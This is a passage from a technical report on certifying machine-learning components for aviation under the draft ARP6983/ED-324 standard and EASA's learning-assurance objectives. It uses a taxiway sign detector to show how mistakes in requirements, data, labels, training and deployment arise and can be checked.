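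The category depends on how the designers divide the work into items. Pai does not name a category, and his architecture could fit either. If the pre-processing, the network and the confirmation logic are separate items, the constituent is a container of items (category 1). If a single software item contains all three along with unrelated code, the constituent is part of that item (category 2). The developers must check that the finished model still behaves like the one they trained. They do this in the system's architecture for category 1 and in the software item's architecture for category 2.

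The engineers then assign the DAL, which depends on the failure condition and not on the kind of network. TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics' *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, a set of slides from the Technical University of Munich, shows this with a classifier for airport signs. The same vision network is the common component of three versions:

- One announces signs to a pilot who remains fully in charge, and needs level D.
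- One also makes emergency stops at "do not enter" signs, which the pilot can override, and needs level C.
- One supports fully autonomous ground operations of uncrewed aircraft, and needs level A or B.

Pai's braking system only issues alerts, so level D is enough. Moving the boundary does not change this, because a missed sign leads to the same missing alert whether the confirmation logic is in the constituent or in the controller.

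Finally, the engineers identify the standard that applies to each piece. ARP4754B and ARP4761A continue to govern the system and its safety assessment. The new standard would govern the constituent's requirements, data and model design. DO-178C and DO-254 would still govern the software and hardware items, including those that implement the model. SAE International and EUROCAE treat the supporting hardware, such as sensors, graphics processors and memory, as ordinary hardware that fails at random.

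### The same missed sign with the boundary moved

Dmitriev and colleagues set the boundary differently in the original braking system, implicitly treating the sign detector as the whole machine-learning component. As Pai describes their architecture, it has no pre-processing stage, and the controller counts the detections. They call this counting "tracking". Pai rejects the name because the logic confirms a detection but does not truly track anything. If both teams used the new standard, the pieces would divide as follows.

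| | Pai: confirmation logic inside | Dmitriev and colleagues: confirmation logic outside |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of the constituent | Pre-processing, detector and confirmation logic | Detector |
| Output at its boundary | One answer for twelve images | One answer for each image |
| Standards for the detector | ARP6983/ED-324 for the model; DO-178C and DO-254 for its implementation | The same |
| Standards for the confirmation logic | ARP6983/ED-324 for its requirements; DO-178C for its code | ARP4754B for the requirements passed to the controller; DO-178C for its code |
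| Element that fails when no confirmation follows | ML constituent | Controller |

An aircraft taxis at dusk after rain, and its detector finds the No Entry sign in four of twelve images, but confirmation requires six. If the ML constituent includes the confirmation logic, the constituent malfunctions because it should confirm the sign and does not. The controller receives no confirmation and correctly sends no alert.

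If the confirmation logic is outside the constituent, the constituent delivered twelve answers, eight of them wrong, and its requirement limits only the average rate of wrong answers. The controller received these answers and failed to "track" the sign. This boundary assigns the failure to the controller, an ordinary program whose code is correct, so an investigator who searches that code for a fault will not find one.

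Dmitriev and colleagues' fault tree does include the cause. According to Pai, the event in the tree was that the controller failed to track signs because the learned component missed them. The tree therefore leads back to the network, but through an element that worked as specified.

Pai's boundary also makes the safety objective easier to apply. He keeps the earlier study's limit on failures to confirm the sign, an average probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. With the confirmation logic inside the boundary, this limit applies directly to the constituent's output. With the logic outside, somebody must convert the limit into a rate of missed images, and the result depends on a threshold in another team's program. If that team raised the threshold from six detections to eight, the same network would have to be more accurate to meet the objective.

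The wider boundary can make a coding mistake harder to locate. If a programmer mistypes the threshold in the confirmation logic, signs go unconfirmed, and the constituent's output looks exactly as it would if glare were the cause. Only a record of the network's individual outputs would distinguish the two causes. With the narrower boundary, the mistyped threshold is in the controller, where an investigator would look for a coding mistake first. Developers who choose the wider boundary can recover this advantage by recording the data between the network and the confirmation logic as well as the constituent's final output.

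### A layer between the system and its items

Aviation has already added an intermediate layer for another technology, integrated modular avionics, in which several aircraft functions share the same computers. Older designs often gave each function its own computer. DO-178C still governs the software for each function, and DO-254 governs the electronic hardware. Neither fully covers the combination, such as the possibility that one program will take processing time that another needs. RTCA's DO-297 gives guidance on that combination.

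Bezzecchi and colleagues compare the new standard to DO-297 because the new standard, like DO-297, would add a layer between the system and its items without changing the standards for either. The comparison works best for properties that belong to the whole. Examining a program alone cannot confirm that it will get enough processing time on a shared computer. Likewise, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, examining items one by one cannot confirm that an implemented model matches the trained one. Developers can check this only after integrating the model into the system or the surrounding software.

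The comparison is weaker for the model itself. An existing standard already covers the design of the programs that run on a shared computer, so DO-297 can concentrate on integration. The machine-learning layer must also cover data collection and training, for which DO-178C has no process. A shared computer also hosts whole programs, whereas a category 2 constituent is inside one. The word "layer" is misleading for category 2, because engineers go from the system to the item before they reach the constituent.

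### Level C as the ceiling

SAE International and EUROCAE limit the first issue of the standard to supervised learning with models that do not adapt in service, and to items assigned DAL C or lower in the safety assessment. The standard applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to ground equipment for air traffic management, which has its own scale of levels and a corresponding limit. The committee presents the limit on levels as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

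On the Munich scale, the ceiling lies between a system that brakes but lets the pilot override it and one that taxis the aircraft by itself. A network with the same parameters and error rate could therefore be eligible in one aircraft and ineligible in another.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has a similar position and will at first accept only supervised models trained offline, in constituents without level A or B items. They also report that the joint committee, in which the regulators take part, has not agreed on initial guidance for those two levels.

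Neither authority accepts the argument that a network can get under the ceiling because it is only a small part of a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA allows no reduction in level for this reason alone, and that the FAA gave no such relief in the one case they describe. A network in a level C flight-planning program needs the full rigour of level C even if it makes up 1% of the code.

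This is reasonable, because a component's size doesn't affect what happens when it goes wrong. But if the failure condition can arise only when another, independent item also goes wrong, ARP4754B allows engineers to take that independence into account when they assign levels to items. Making the network a sub-component of the same program provides no such independence.

The first issue of the new standard also leaves out human factors and information security. Human factors matter for the braking system, which can stay at level D only while the crew keep looking for the signs themselves. The standard would not require the applicant to examine that assumption, so the applicant would have to do so by other means.

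### The cruise-level adviser

The FAA has worked through one case at the low end of the scale, the level D network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins and the FAA chose it as a trial because the function only advises and a pilot decides whether to climb.

The FAA handled the case through an issue paper, which records how an applicant may deal with a certification question that existing guidance does not answer. Collins began with a white paper that described the network's design and intended use, including its ODD. The white paper also explained where the training data came from, how the developers prepared them, and which tools and settings they used in training. It included test results to show that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy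 and reliability.

The two sides then agreed on a means of compliance, and the FAA approved an issue paper (project number SP06883WI-Q). The issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular kinds of equipment. The approval covers a method for showing compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, do not report that the FAA has approved a finished product.

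Bezzecchi and colleagues call the network a software sub-component. Under Draft 7, it would probably be a category 2 constituent, although the FAA reached its agreement without the new standard. If the network does fit that category, the case shows that an authority can assess a learned part inside an item without first making it a separate item.

The cruising-altitude adviser is a weaker precedent for the sign detector. The adviser's network stands in for a conventional algorithm, and if that algorithm can supply the right answer for any input, the developers can generate as many test cases as they like. No algorithm gives the right answer for every photograph of a wet taxiway. The adviser also leaves the pilot time to question a strange recommendation, while the sign detector has about 1.2 seconds to find a sign.

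The agreement also shows how the two authorities differ. EASA prefers to write general guidance before applying it to projects, whereas the FAA learns from individual projects and expects broader standards to follow. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that the FAA is uneasy about ARP6983/ED-324 because it emphasises the development process over measurements of the deployed model.

### A standard still in draft

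The joint committee has missed its target of June 2026 for ARP6983/ED-324. SAE International's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and, according to SAE International and EUROCAE, produced about 1,800 comments. The two halves of the committee then finished Draft 7 at a meeting in Brussels, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products’ development and certification*. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from 1 August to mid-September 2025. SAE International planned a second ballot for March 2026.

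The original target for ED-324 was June 2026, but EUROCAE's annual report that month still listed it among almost 150 standards under development (EUROCAE, 2026). In late October, the working group's web page described the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Publication by that date is unconfirmed, so the definitions of the constituent and its two categories remain those of Draft 7, which the committee warned might change.

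Some of the supporting material will come later still. In August 2025, the committee planned to publish worked use cases in the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE now gives 30 June 2027 as the target for a report on use cases. It gives the same date for a report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions rather than from labelled examples. Even if the standard appears on time, the first applicants may have to draw their boundaries without official examples.

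The delay affects EASA, which had hoped to use the standard in its own rulemaking. Bezzecchi and colleagues had already reported that the agency's main concern about ED-324 was whether it would be ready in time. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). An NPA, or notice of proposed amendment, is a draft open for public comment. EASA describes this one as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act.

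The proposal is not yet in force. AVweb reported on 10 September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. The proposal sets general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers AI that assists people (Level 1 in EASA's classification) or works cooperatively with them (Level 2). These levels describe how people and machines divide the work and are distinct from DALs, which depend on severity.

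A second proposal is to link the general standards to the existing rules for each part of aviation, which EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* it would do. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as the year for this, but in September AVweb still described it as a future step. EASA intends to amend rules including those for pilot licensing, air traffic management and aerodromes, along with all related certification specifications.

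The new version of EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, is also a draft. EASA released it in June 2026 and opened it for ten weeks of consultation. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and logic) and Level 3 (advanced automation), in which a human user may be absent during the operation. It therefore covers more techniques than the first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 would.

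Issue 02 remains the latest finished version. EASA says it is not definitive guidance but lets applicants use it until formal rules exist, and EASA can refer to it in the documents it writes for individual certification projects. An applicant who wants to certify a sign detector before the standard appears would therefore have to agree on the detector's boundary directly with EASA or the FAA.

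## Finding mistakes in requirements, data and training

Once engineers have defined the boundary of an ML constituent, they have to look for mistakes in the work that produced it, including writing requirements, filming taxiways, labelling images and choosing a network. This is necessary because a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it (EASA, 2026).

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped life cycle

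Learning assurance is the planned work of finding and correcting errors in a data-driven learning process. EASA also wants it to show that the trained model generalises well enough and is robust enough.

Conventional projects follow a V-shaped life cycle. Engineers work down the left side from requirements through design to code, then up the right side, testing the result against each level of requirements. EASA extends the V into a W. On the first way down, the team writes the constituent's requirements, manages the data and prepares the learning process. It trains the model at the bottom and verifies it on the way up. On the second way down, the team converts the model into the form that will run on the aircraft. On the second way up, it verifies the converted model and independently checks the data and the learning.

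If the detector already misses too many signs when the team tests it at the middle peak of the W, an investigator can tell that the mistake happened before anyone converted the model for the aircraft.

The steps at the top of the W are ordinary system development, and the steps below them are new. Items without machine learning go through their own V at the same time. The team will also repeat parts of the W, because it may need to collect more images after a poor result.

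EASA sets numbered objectives for each step, with the prefix DA for planning and requirements, DM for data management and LM for learning. The numbers here come from Issue 02 of its concept paper, and EASA could still change them in Issue 03.

### Requirements and operating conditions

The earliest mistakes may have nothing to do with machine learning. At 30 knots, the aircraft in Pai's braking example covers about 66 metres while the pilot reacts and brakes. If an engineer requires detection from only 60 metres, and the team trains and tests the detector on images of signs filmed from 60 metres or closer, testing will not reveal the mistake. Even a detector that met the requirement perfectly would warn the crew too late. Engineers can find the mistake by comparing the requirement with the system-level calculation. EASA leaves this validation to established methods such as those of ARP4754B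 (DA-07).

The ODD is a newer kind of requirement. Under DA-03, EASA has the applicant define the ODD's parameters, such as visibility or time of day, and trace them to the conditions in which the whole system will operate. The team may need parameters that nobody considered at system level, such as camera blur from vibration. The permitted range of one parameter may also depend on the value of another.

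A team can easily miss such a dependence. It might list rain and dusk separately and overlook low light reflected from wet concrete. The omission leaves a gap in the collection plan and then in the dataset, so the model is unreliable in those conditions. No test drawn from the same plan will reveal the problem. EASA therefore asks experts in both the affected system and the constituent to review the ODD for correctness and completeness.

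A requirement can be poor even when the ODD is complete. Suppose that wet dusk accounts for 1% of taxiing, and that the detector misses 60% of sign images in those conditions and 8% otherwise. Its average miss rate is 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 8%, or about 8.5%, which is within the limit of one in ten. *Data-centric ODD Characterization for ML-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes a technique from the car industry that would expose the problem. Engineers divide the ODD into smaller pieces, called µODDs, and tie validation tests to each piece, so wet dusk would have its own miss rate.

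### Collecting and preparing the data

Before collecting data, the team sets data quality requirements (DA-04). EASA starts from ED-76A, a standard for processing aeronautical data such as navigation databases. The requirements cover properties such as accuracy, resolution, format, origin and integrity.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) lists DO-200B, the American counterpart of ED-76A, among the standards that are insufficient for AI-based systems. The paper attributes the shortcoming to the change from requirements-driven to data-driven development. A runway length in a navigation database is right or wrong on its own, but a training set of taxiway images can be wrong as a whole even when every image is sharp and correctly labelled, for example if they were all taken at noon.

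Under DM-07, the applicant verifies the data throughout data management. EASA suggests means of checking five qualities:

- completeness, meaning that the data cover the requirements and the ODD;
- representativeness, meaning that the data follow the right distribution;
- accuracy and correctness;
- traceability to the original source;
- independence between the datasets.

One way to check completeness is to divide each ODD parameter into ranges and count the images in every combination. Ten parameters with five ranges each give 5¹⁰ combinations, almost ten million. A collection of 50,000 images could cover at most 0.5% of them, so somebody has to decide which empty combinations matter.

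To check whether the dataset is representative, the team can use standard statistical tests, for example to compare the times of day in the dataset with those of real taxiing. EASA acknowledges that checks on such simple parameters may not be enough for images, because nobody can list every possible background.

Preparation can damage good data. EASA mentions harmonising units as a typical cleaning step, and a mistake there could cause another form of the altitude bug. If a table mixes feet and metres, training will run normally and fit the parameters to the mixed values.

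A cleaning script can also remove images that the team needs. If it discards overexposed images as corrupt, it discards the images that show glare. The original footage is still complete, so a reviewer who checks only the footage will find nothing wrong. EASA asks for each dataset to be unambiguously traceable to its source and for every operation to be reproducible. With those records, a reviewer can compare the number of wet-dusk images before and after cleaning.

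### Labels that hide a miss

The labels determine which outputs the team counts as misses, so a labelling mistake can change a test result without any change in the detector.

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 images of No Entry signs, and the detector misses the sign in 1,200 of them. Its miss rate is 12%, above the 10% limit. Now suppose the annotators overlook 400 of the signs and label those images "no sign". If the detector misses one of these signs too, the test counts its output as correct.

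| What the annotators did | Images with a sign label | Misses counted | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled every sign | 10,000 | 1,200 | 12.0% |
| Overlooked 400 signs at random | 9,600 | 1,152 | 12.0% |
| Overlooked 400 faint signs, 350 of which the detector also missed | 9,600 | 850 | 8.9% |

Random oversights hardly affect the result, because they remove hits and misses in proportion. The case in the last row is dangerous because glare makes the annotators and the detector miss many of the same signs. The detector now passes, and the 50 faint signs that it did find count as false alarms.

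The opposite mistake makes a detector look worse than it is. Suppose 300 of 10,000 images labeled as showing the target sign show a different red sign. A detector with a true miss rate of 8% misses 776 of the 9,700 real target signs. If it correctly ignores the other 300, those also count as misses, and the measured rate becomes 10.8%. The team may then spend months improving a detector that was already good enough.

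Wrong labels in the training set cause the detector to ignore faint signs. If the same annotators also label the test set, the test may not reveal this weakness.

DM-02-SL requires the labels to meet the data quality requirements, and EASA calls for special attention to label verification. A second annotator could check the labels, but may overlook the same washed-out sign as the first. Comparing the labels with the aircraft's recorded position and a map of the airport's signs would be better, since neither depends on the light.

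### Neighbouring frames in different datasets

The team divides its data into three sets (DM-06). It uses the training set to adjust the parameters, the validation set to choose between versions of the model, and the test set to measure the performance of the chosen version. For safety-related applications, EASA says the test set should share no data points with the other two.

A team using video can follow this rule and still defeat its purpose, because consecutive images are separate data points but nearly identical. The braking system examines twelve images in 1.2 seconds, and an aircraft at 30 knots moves about 1.5 metres between images.

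Suppose a team films 1,000 approaches to signs and keeps twelve images from each approach. It assigns 80% of the images at random to training and 20% to testing (the validation set is omitted here for simplicity). A test image with a neighbour on each side then has a 1 − 0.2², or 96%, probability of having at least one of those neighbours in the training set.

Suppose also that the detector misses 3% of images from approaches it has trained on and 14% from new ones. The test will show a miss rate of about 3%, but the crew will experience a rate of 14%. If the team had assigned all the images from each approach to either the training set or the test set, the test would have shown a miss rate of about 14%, and the detector would have failed the test.

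A smaller overlap is harder to notice. If 60% of the test images come from approaches that are also in the training set, the expected result is

0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 14% = 7.4%,

which is believable and within the limit. This matters at lower assurance levels, because EASA also suggests that low-criticality applications might be allowed some ratio of common data. The example shows why a team should work out the effect of an overlap before accepting it.

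Keeping all the images from an approach in either the training data or the test data may not be enough. If the team films the same sign on two days and uses one recording for training and the other for testing, the detector may do well on the test because it has learned that sign's background. The data quality requirements should therefore state whether the team must keep together all the images from an approach, of a sign or from an airport. A reviewer can then check the split from the recording details without looking at the images.

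### Choosing and training the model

Under EASA's LM-02, the applicant sets requirements for the learning process. These include the model family, the loss function, the parameter initialisation method, acceptable levels of robustness and stability, and the expected performance on all three datasets. If the team writes these figures down before training, it cannot later change the targets to match its results.

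Teams can easily choose an unsuitable loss function. If signs appear in only 2% of the training images and the loss treats all images alike, a model that never detects anything is right 98% of the time. The team may see a falling loss and high accuracy while the detector misses most signs. EASA asks applicants to describe how the loss function relates to the performance metrics, and a reviewer who checks how it relates to the miss rate should notice the mismatch.

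The model can also be too simple to distinguish a No Entry sign from other red signs (bias), or so complex that it fits the peculiarities of the training images (variance). To balance the two (LM-07-SL), the team can train several times, holding back a different part of the data each time, and compare the results.

Objective LM-05 requires the applicant only to document the result of training, including curves of the loss and the error metrics, and performance on the validation set. These records can reveal mistakes, but they do not prove that the model is good. If the loss falls on the training set and rises on the validation set, the model is fitting peculiarities of the training images. If both losses stay high, the team may have stopped training too early or chosen too simple a model.

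The training software can contain bugs, and LM-03 covers its qualification. A simpler mistake is to save the parameters from the wrong training run. The delivered model is then a working detector that does not match the records. Repeating the evaluation on the delivered file would reveal the mistake.

### Verifying the trained model

The applicant begins verification by measuring the model's performance on the test set, under LM-09. In EASA's anticipated means of compliance, the applicant then passes the result to the safety assessment. LM-10 adds tests against the individual requirements.

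Even a good test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a detector fails and the team studies the missed images, collects similar ones, retrains the detector and repeats the test. After a few rounds, the team has in effect designed the detector for those test images. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set and force the team to create a new, independent one. A log of every use of the test set would let a reviewer judge whether it needs replacing.

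LM-04 requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds". A bound limits the gap G between the error measured in development and the error expected in operation. Such a statement has the form

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ,

where ε is the tolerated gap and δ is the tolerated probability that the gap is larger. The probability is over the datasets that the team might have drawn. One classical bound that EASA gives is

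G < √{[d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n},

where n is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, measures the complexity of the model family. With illustrative values of n = 100,000, d = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is about 0.55. A detector that misses 5% of its training images could therefore miss up to 60% in service without contradicting the bound.

EASA accepts that generalization bounds for large models, including neural networks, are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of training data. For now, it points applicants to bounds that do not depend on the model's complexity but require a large test set. Both kinds of bound rely on the data coming from the operating distribution. If the team filmed only at noon, even a tight bound would not apply to the detector's performance at other times of day.

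Two more objectives concern disturbed and unusual inputs. For stability (LM-13's counterpart, LM-12), the team checks that small fluctuations, such as sensor noise, do not disrupt the output anywhere in the ODD. For robustness (LM-13), it tests adverse conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the expected distribution, and inputs designed to cause errors. Mathematical proof could help here, but EASA considers current methods limited to local evaluations. For example, a proof might show that slight changes to one image of a sign cannot alter the model's answer, but it would not cover other images.

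The table collects an example of a mistake from each stage.

| Error | Trace left | Possible failure | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements: detection distance too short | Data and tests that stop at 60 metres | Alert comes too late to stop | Compare with the system-level calculation (DA-07) |
| ODD: glare on wet concrete omitted | No such condition in the collection plan | Missed signs at wet dusk | Expert review of parameters and combinations (DA-07) |
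| Collection: all wet images taken at noon | Skewed dataset | Missed signs at other times of day | Completeness and representativeness checks (DM-07) |
| Preparation: overexposed images discarded | Gap between source data and training set | Missed signs in glare | Trace and repeat each operation (DM-07) |
| Labelling: faint signs marked "no sign" | Wrong answers in training and test sets | Missed faint signs despite a passed test | Independent relabelling; comparison with an airport map (DM-02-SL, DM-07) |
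| Division: neighbouring frames separated | Near-duplicates in training and test sets | Miss rate in service far above the measured rate | Division by approach, sign or airport (DM-06, DM-07) |
| Model choice: loss function ignores the rarity of signs | Parameters that favour non-detection | Most signs missed despite high accuracy | Review the link between loss and miss rate (LM-02) |
| Training: stopped too early | Poorly fitted parameters | Too many misses in all conditions | Inspect the training curves (LM-05) |
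| Verification: test set reused after each correction | Model fitted to the test images | Unexpected misses in service | Log each use; create a new test set (LM-09) |

The mistakes in labelling, dividing the data and verification are especially serious because they corrupt the measurement of the model's performance as well as the model itself. A sound test set would at least show that something is wrong for most of the other mistakes.

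### The checks in practice

These objectives specify what an applicant must demonstrate, but not always how. EASA managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical methods. Its members were Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE, and Numalis, a company that works on formal methods for AI. EASA (2024) used the project's first findings in Issue 02 and planned to use the rest in its rulemaking.

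The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports on three applications:

- a speech recogniser for air traffic control instructions, with a target of no more than 10% wrong words;
- an image-based inspection system for dents and lightning damage, with a target accuracy of 95%;
- ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, for which a network must reproduce existing lookup tables completely.

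The drone system is the easiest to check because an engineer can compare the network's outputs with the tables and list each entry the network gets wrong.

To assess completeness and representativeness, the consortium reviewed more than 80 academic methods, tools and other references, and identified over fifteen factors that influence these qualities. It tried the most promising methods on small datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on the aviation applications. Some gave useful information about tables and images, but the attempts on numerical representations of speech were not helpful.

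None of the methods could isolate even some of the fifteen or so factors, and the MLEAP Consortium concluded that all of them remain "fuzzy" and require rigorous expert analysis. To satisfy DM-07, an applicant therefore needs more than a score from one program. Experts must explain why the data are good enough, and an assessor must be able to challenge their explanation.

The consortium recommends using the ODD to plan the data before collecting it, then using the trained model to find weaknesses in the data. The model would reveal some gaps that the ODD's writers overlooked. But if the team finds these weaknesses by studying misses on the test set, the test set is no longer independent, so it is better to use the validation set.

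The MLEAP Consortium found that some measures based on the size of a network's parameters correlate negatively with generalisation, so a team that trusted one might choose the worse of two models. The consortium also lists unsuitable choices of training objective, data split, model complexity and evaluation metric among common development mistakes, which suggests that the mistakes in the table are typical.

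### A sign detector at levels D and C

In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) examined whether a convolutional neural network with frozen parameters could meet the existing software standard, DO-178C, at level D. They went through the standard's objectives one at a time.

Their design places training at the system level, before software development begins. The software team receives the finished network as a set of low-level requirements and writes code that performs the network's additions and multiplications. This approach is borrowed from DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development. The high-level requirements remain ordinary text, so engineers can review them and test against them in the usual way.

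Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel concluded that a project could meet every level D objective under their assumptions, because level D has no objectives for low-level requirements. But they ruled out storing the parameters as a separate data file under DO-178C's rules for such files, because the team would then have to verify all the behaviour resulting from the file.

The argument does not hold at level C, where the objectives for low-level requirements apply. DO-178C also requires measuring how much of the code the tests have exercised, but an assessor learns little about a network from this. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel cite an experiment in which a single random input exercised all of a network's code. A network runs the same instructions on different numbers whether a sign is clear or washed out.

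This study analyses the standards and does not test a finished product. Its weak point is that it places training before software development, which means that mistakes in collecting and labelling images also happen before software development. A project could therefore meet all the level D software objectives with a detector trained on bad labels, and tests against the high-level requirements would expose the problem only if the test labels were sound. DO-178C at level D leaves this gap for learning assurance to fill.

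Members of the same Munich group then applied the approach to airport signs. *Runway Sign Classifier* describes upgrading a detector from level D to level C by using two dissimilar neural networks. The second network can compensate for a weakness that only the first has. But if both learn from images in which annotators overlooked the faint signs, both may miss those signs. The developers would have to examine the data as well as the architectures before claiming that the networks are independent.

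### The wrong outputs that remain

A team can complete every step of the W and still deliver a detector that misses 900 of 10,000 test images, or 9%, if the limit is 10%. Completing the process does not show that these misses are harmless, because their effect depends on how they are distributed. Suppose the images come from about 833 approaches of twelve images each. If the misses are spread evenly, the detector misses about one image per approach, and the confirmation logic, which needs six detections, still confirms every sign. If the same 900 misses include every image from 75 approaches, the crew receive no warning at those 75 signs.

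The team can distinguish these cases by grouping the results by approach and by condition. This helps with misses in the test set, but the detector will also be used on taxiways that the team never filmed, and nobody can list the signs it will miss there. Similarly, as in conventional development assurance, mistakes may remain even when reviewers find no more.

The harm also depends on factors outside the detector. A missed sign on an empty taxiway may have no consequence, while the same miss at the entrance to an active runway could lead to a collision. Training records and test scores contain no information about this, so the safety analysts have to judge the harm from the measured performance, the design of the rest of the system and how the crew will use it.

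## Turning the trained model into airborne software and hardware

A test score describes the model that ran on the training computer. The aircraft runs a different program on a different processor, often with less precise numbers. Safety analysts can rely on the score only if both programs give the same or nearly the same answers.

Producing the airborne program is mostly ordinary engineering. The parameters no longer change, so the trained model defines what the software must compute. If an engineer copies it wrongly, a colleague can locate and repair the fault without retraining the model. Even a perfect copy has the trained model's weaknesses, so it will still miss the No Entry sign in the glare.

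### From the training framework to the aircraft

Developers usually train a network in a framework, a software library such as Keras or PyTorch. In most industries they then hand the network to a deployment program, which assigns calculations to processors as it runs. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) explains that this is a problem for safety-critical software because such programs reveal little about how they calculate and may alter the model slightly, for example by doing some multiplications with less precise numbers.

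The draft standard ARP6983/ED-324 describes a more controlled route:

1. Training produces the trained model, which exists only inside the framework.
2. The developers export an ML model description. It records every operation, the connections between operations and the parameter values, and it leaves out matters of training such as the loss function.
3. If the ML constituent spans several items, the developers divide the description among them. They might assign the convolutions to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits designers can configure, and the rest to a processor.
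4. The description joins the constituent's requirements for accuracy and timing as the input to DO-178C work for software or DO-254 work for hardware.
5. Engineers write or generate the code, compile it and load it onto the target hardware, which is the computer that will fly.

The description has to be precise enough for engineers who have never seen the training code to build the same function from it.

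### Faults with a location

Machine-learning frameworks can implement the same named operation differently. Many image networks use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. When the windows do not fit the image exactly, the software pads the edges. Gauffriau and colleagues found that Keras pads only the right and bottom edges, while PyTorch pads opposite edges equally. For example, suppose a row holds the values 1, 7 and 5, and each window is two values wide. With the Keras rule, the windows are (1, 7) and (5, padding), which give 7 and 5. With one PyTorch pad at each end, the windows are (padding, 1) and (7, 5), which give 1 and 7. An engineer who assumes that the two rules match will build a different network from the one the team tested.

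Arrays can also end up in the wrong orientation. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) describes an FPGA design that requires each block of parameters in transposed form, with rows and columns exchanged. For an input of (1, 2) and a parameter block with rows (1, 3) and (0, 1), the correct product is (1, 5), but if the engineer forgets to transpose the block, the result is (7, 2). The blocks are always square, so a forgotten transposition causes no size mismatch and no error message.

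Overflow occurs when a result is too large for its number format. The same FPGA design multiplies 8-bit numbers, adds the products in 32 bits and cuts the sum back to 8 bits for output. A signed 8-bit number can only hold values from −128 to 127. If the hardware keeps only the lowest eight bits, a sum of 300 becomes 44, and strong evidence of a sign turns into weak evidence. This fault may stay hidden until a bright scene produces a large enough sum, much as the altitude bug did until the main sensor dropped out.

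All three cases fit DO-178C's causal chain. For example, the engineer's wrong assumption about padding is the error, the padding instruction is the fault, and a missed alert for a sign near the edge of the image may be the failure. An investigator can locate the instruction by comparing the two programs layer by layer to find the first layer where their values differ.

### Exact and approximate replication

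Semantics preservation means that the deployed model keeps the behaviour of the trained one. Gauffriau and colleagues understand the draft standard to require exact reproduction. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) propose a looser test in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*. Under their test, the deployed model must implement the description and meet every performance limit that the trained model met.

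Exact replication means bit-for-bit identical outputs. It is difficult because computers round numbers, and the result depends on when they round. The common 32-bit floating-point format (FP32) holds about seven significant decimal digits. In this format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer rounds the first sum to 100,000,000. If the compiler changes the order to (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1, the answer is 1.

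Processors also differ in when they round. Some have a fused multiply-add instruction, which multiplies and adds with a single rounding at the end. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might calculate 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds the product to 5.61 before subtracting, it gets 0.01. With a fused instruction, it subtracts from the unrounded product, 5.6088, and gets 0.0088.

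Valot and colleagues sort these matters into four levels of detail, each of which includes the levels above it in the table.

| Level | What the description specifies | Example of a difference it removes |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematics of each operation | Another padding rule |
| SL1 | Number formats and the treatment of values outside their range | Overflow handled in another way |
| SL2 | The order of additions and multiplications, and the approximations for functions such as the exponential | A sum that depends on its order |
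| SL3 | The hardware unit for each operation and the rounding rule | A fused multiply-add |

Only a match at SL3 gives identical outputs. ONNX, a widely used file format for exchanging networks, reaches SL0, and some of its definitions lack important details even at that level. An ONNX file therefore leaves many rounding decisions to whoever writes the code.

### A detection lost to rounding

A tiny numerical difference matters most when the software turns a score into a yes or no. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, one of the two networks uses a confidence threshold of 95%. Suppose the taxiway detector has the same threshold, and its last step multiplies three inputs, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, by three trained parameters and adds the products:

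0.644 × 0.9 + 0.354 × 0.8 + 0.184 × 0.5 = 0.9548.

The score is above 0.95, so the trained model reports a sign. To save memory, the engineers quantise the parameters, which means that they store them in a coarser format. Here they keep two decimal places:

0.64 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.946.

The deployed model detects no sign. If this image would have been the sixth detection out of twelve, the confirmation logic does not confirm the sign and the crew receive no alert.

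The engineers can work out in advance which images have scores that rounding could push across the threshold. Rounding to two decimals moves each parameter by at most 0.005, so with these inputs the score moves by at most 0.005 × (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.011. Rounding therefore cannot move a score above 0.961 or below 0.939 across the threshold.

Rounding can also turn misses into detections. If 40 of 10,000 test images change from detections to misses and 40 from misses to detections, the miss rate stays the same although 80 answers differ. Approximate replication can therefore preserve the miss rate without preserving individual answers. Unless replication is exact, an engineer who replays a missed image on the training computer may see a detection, which complicates an investigation.

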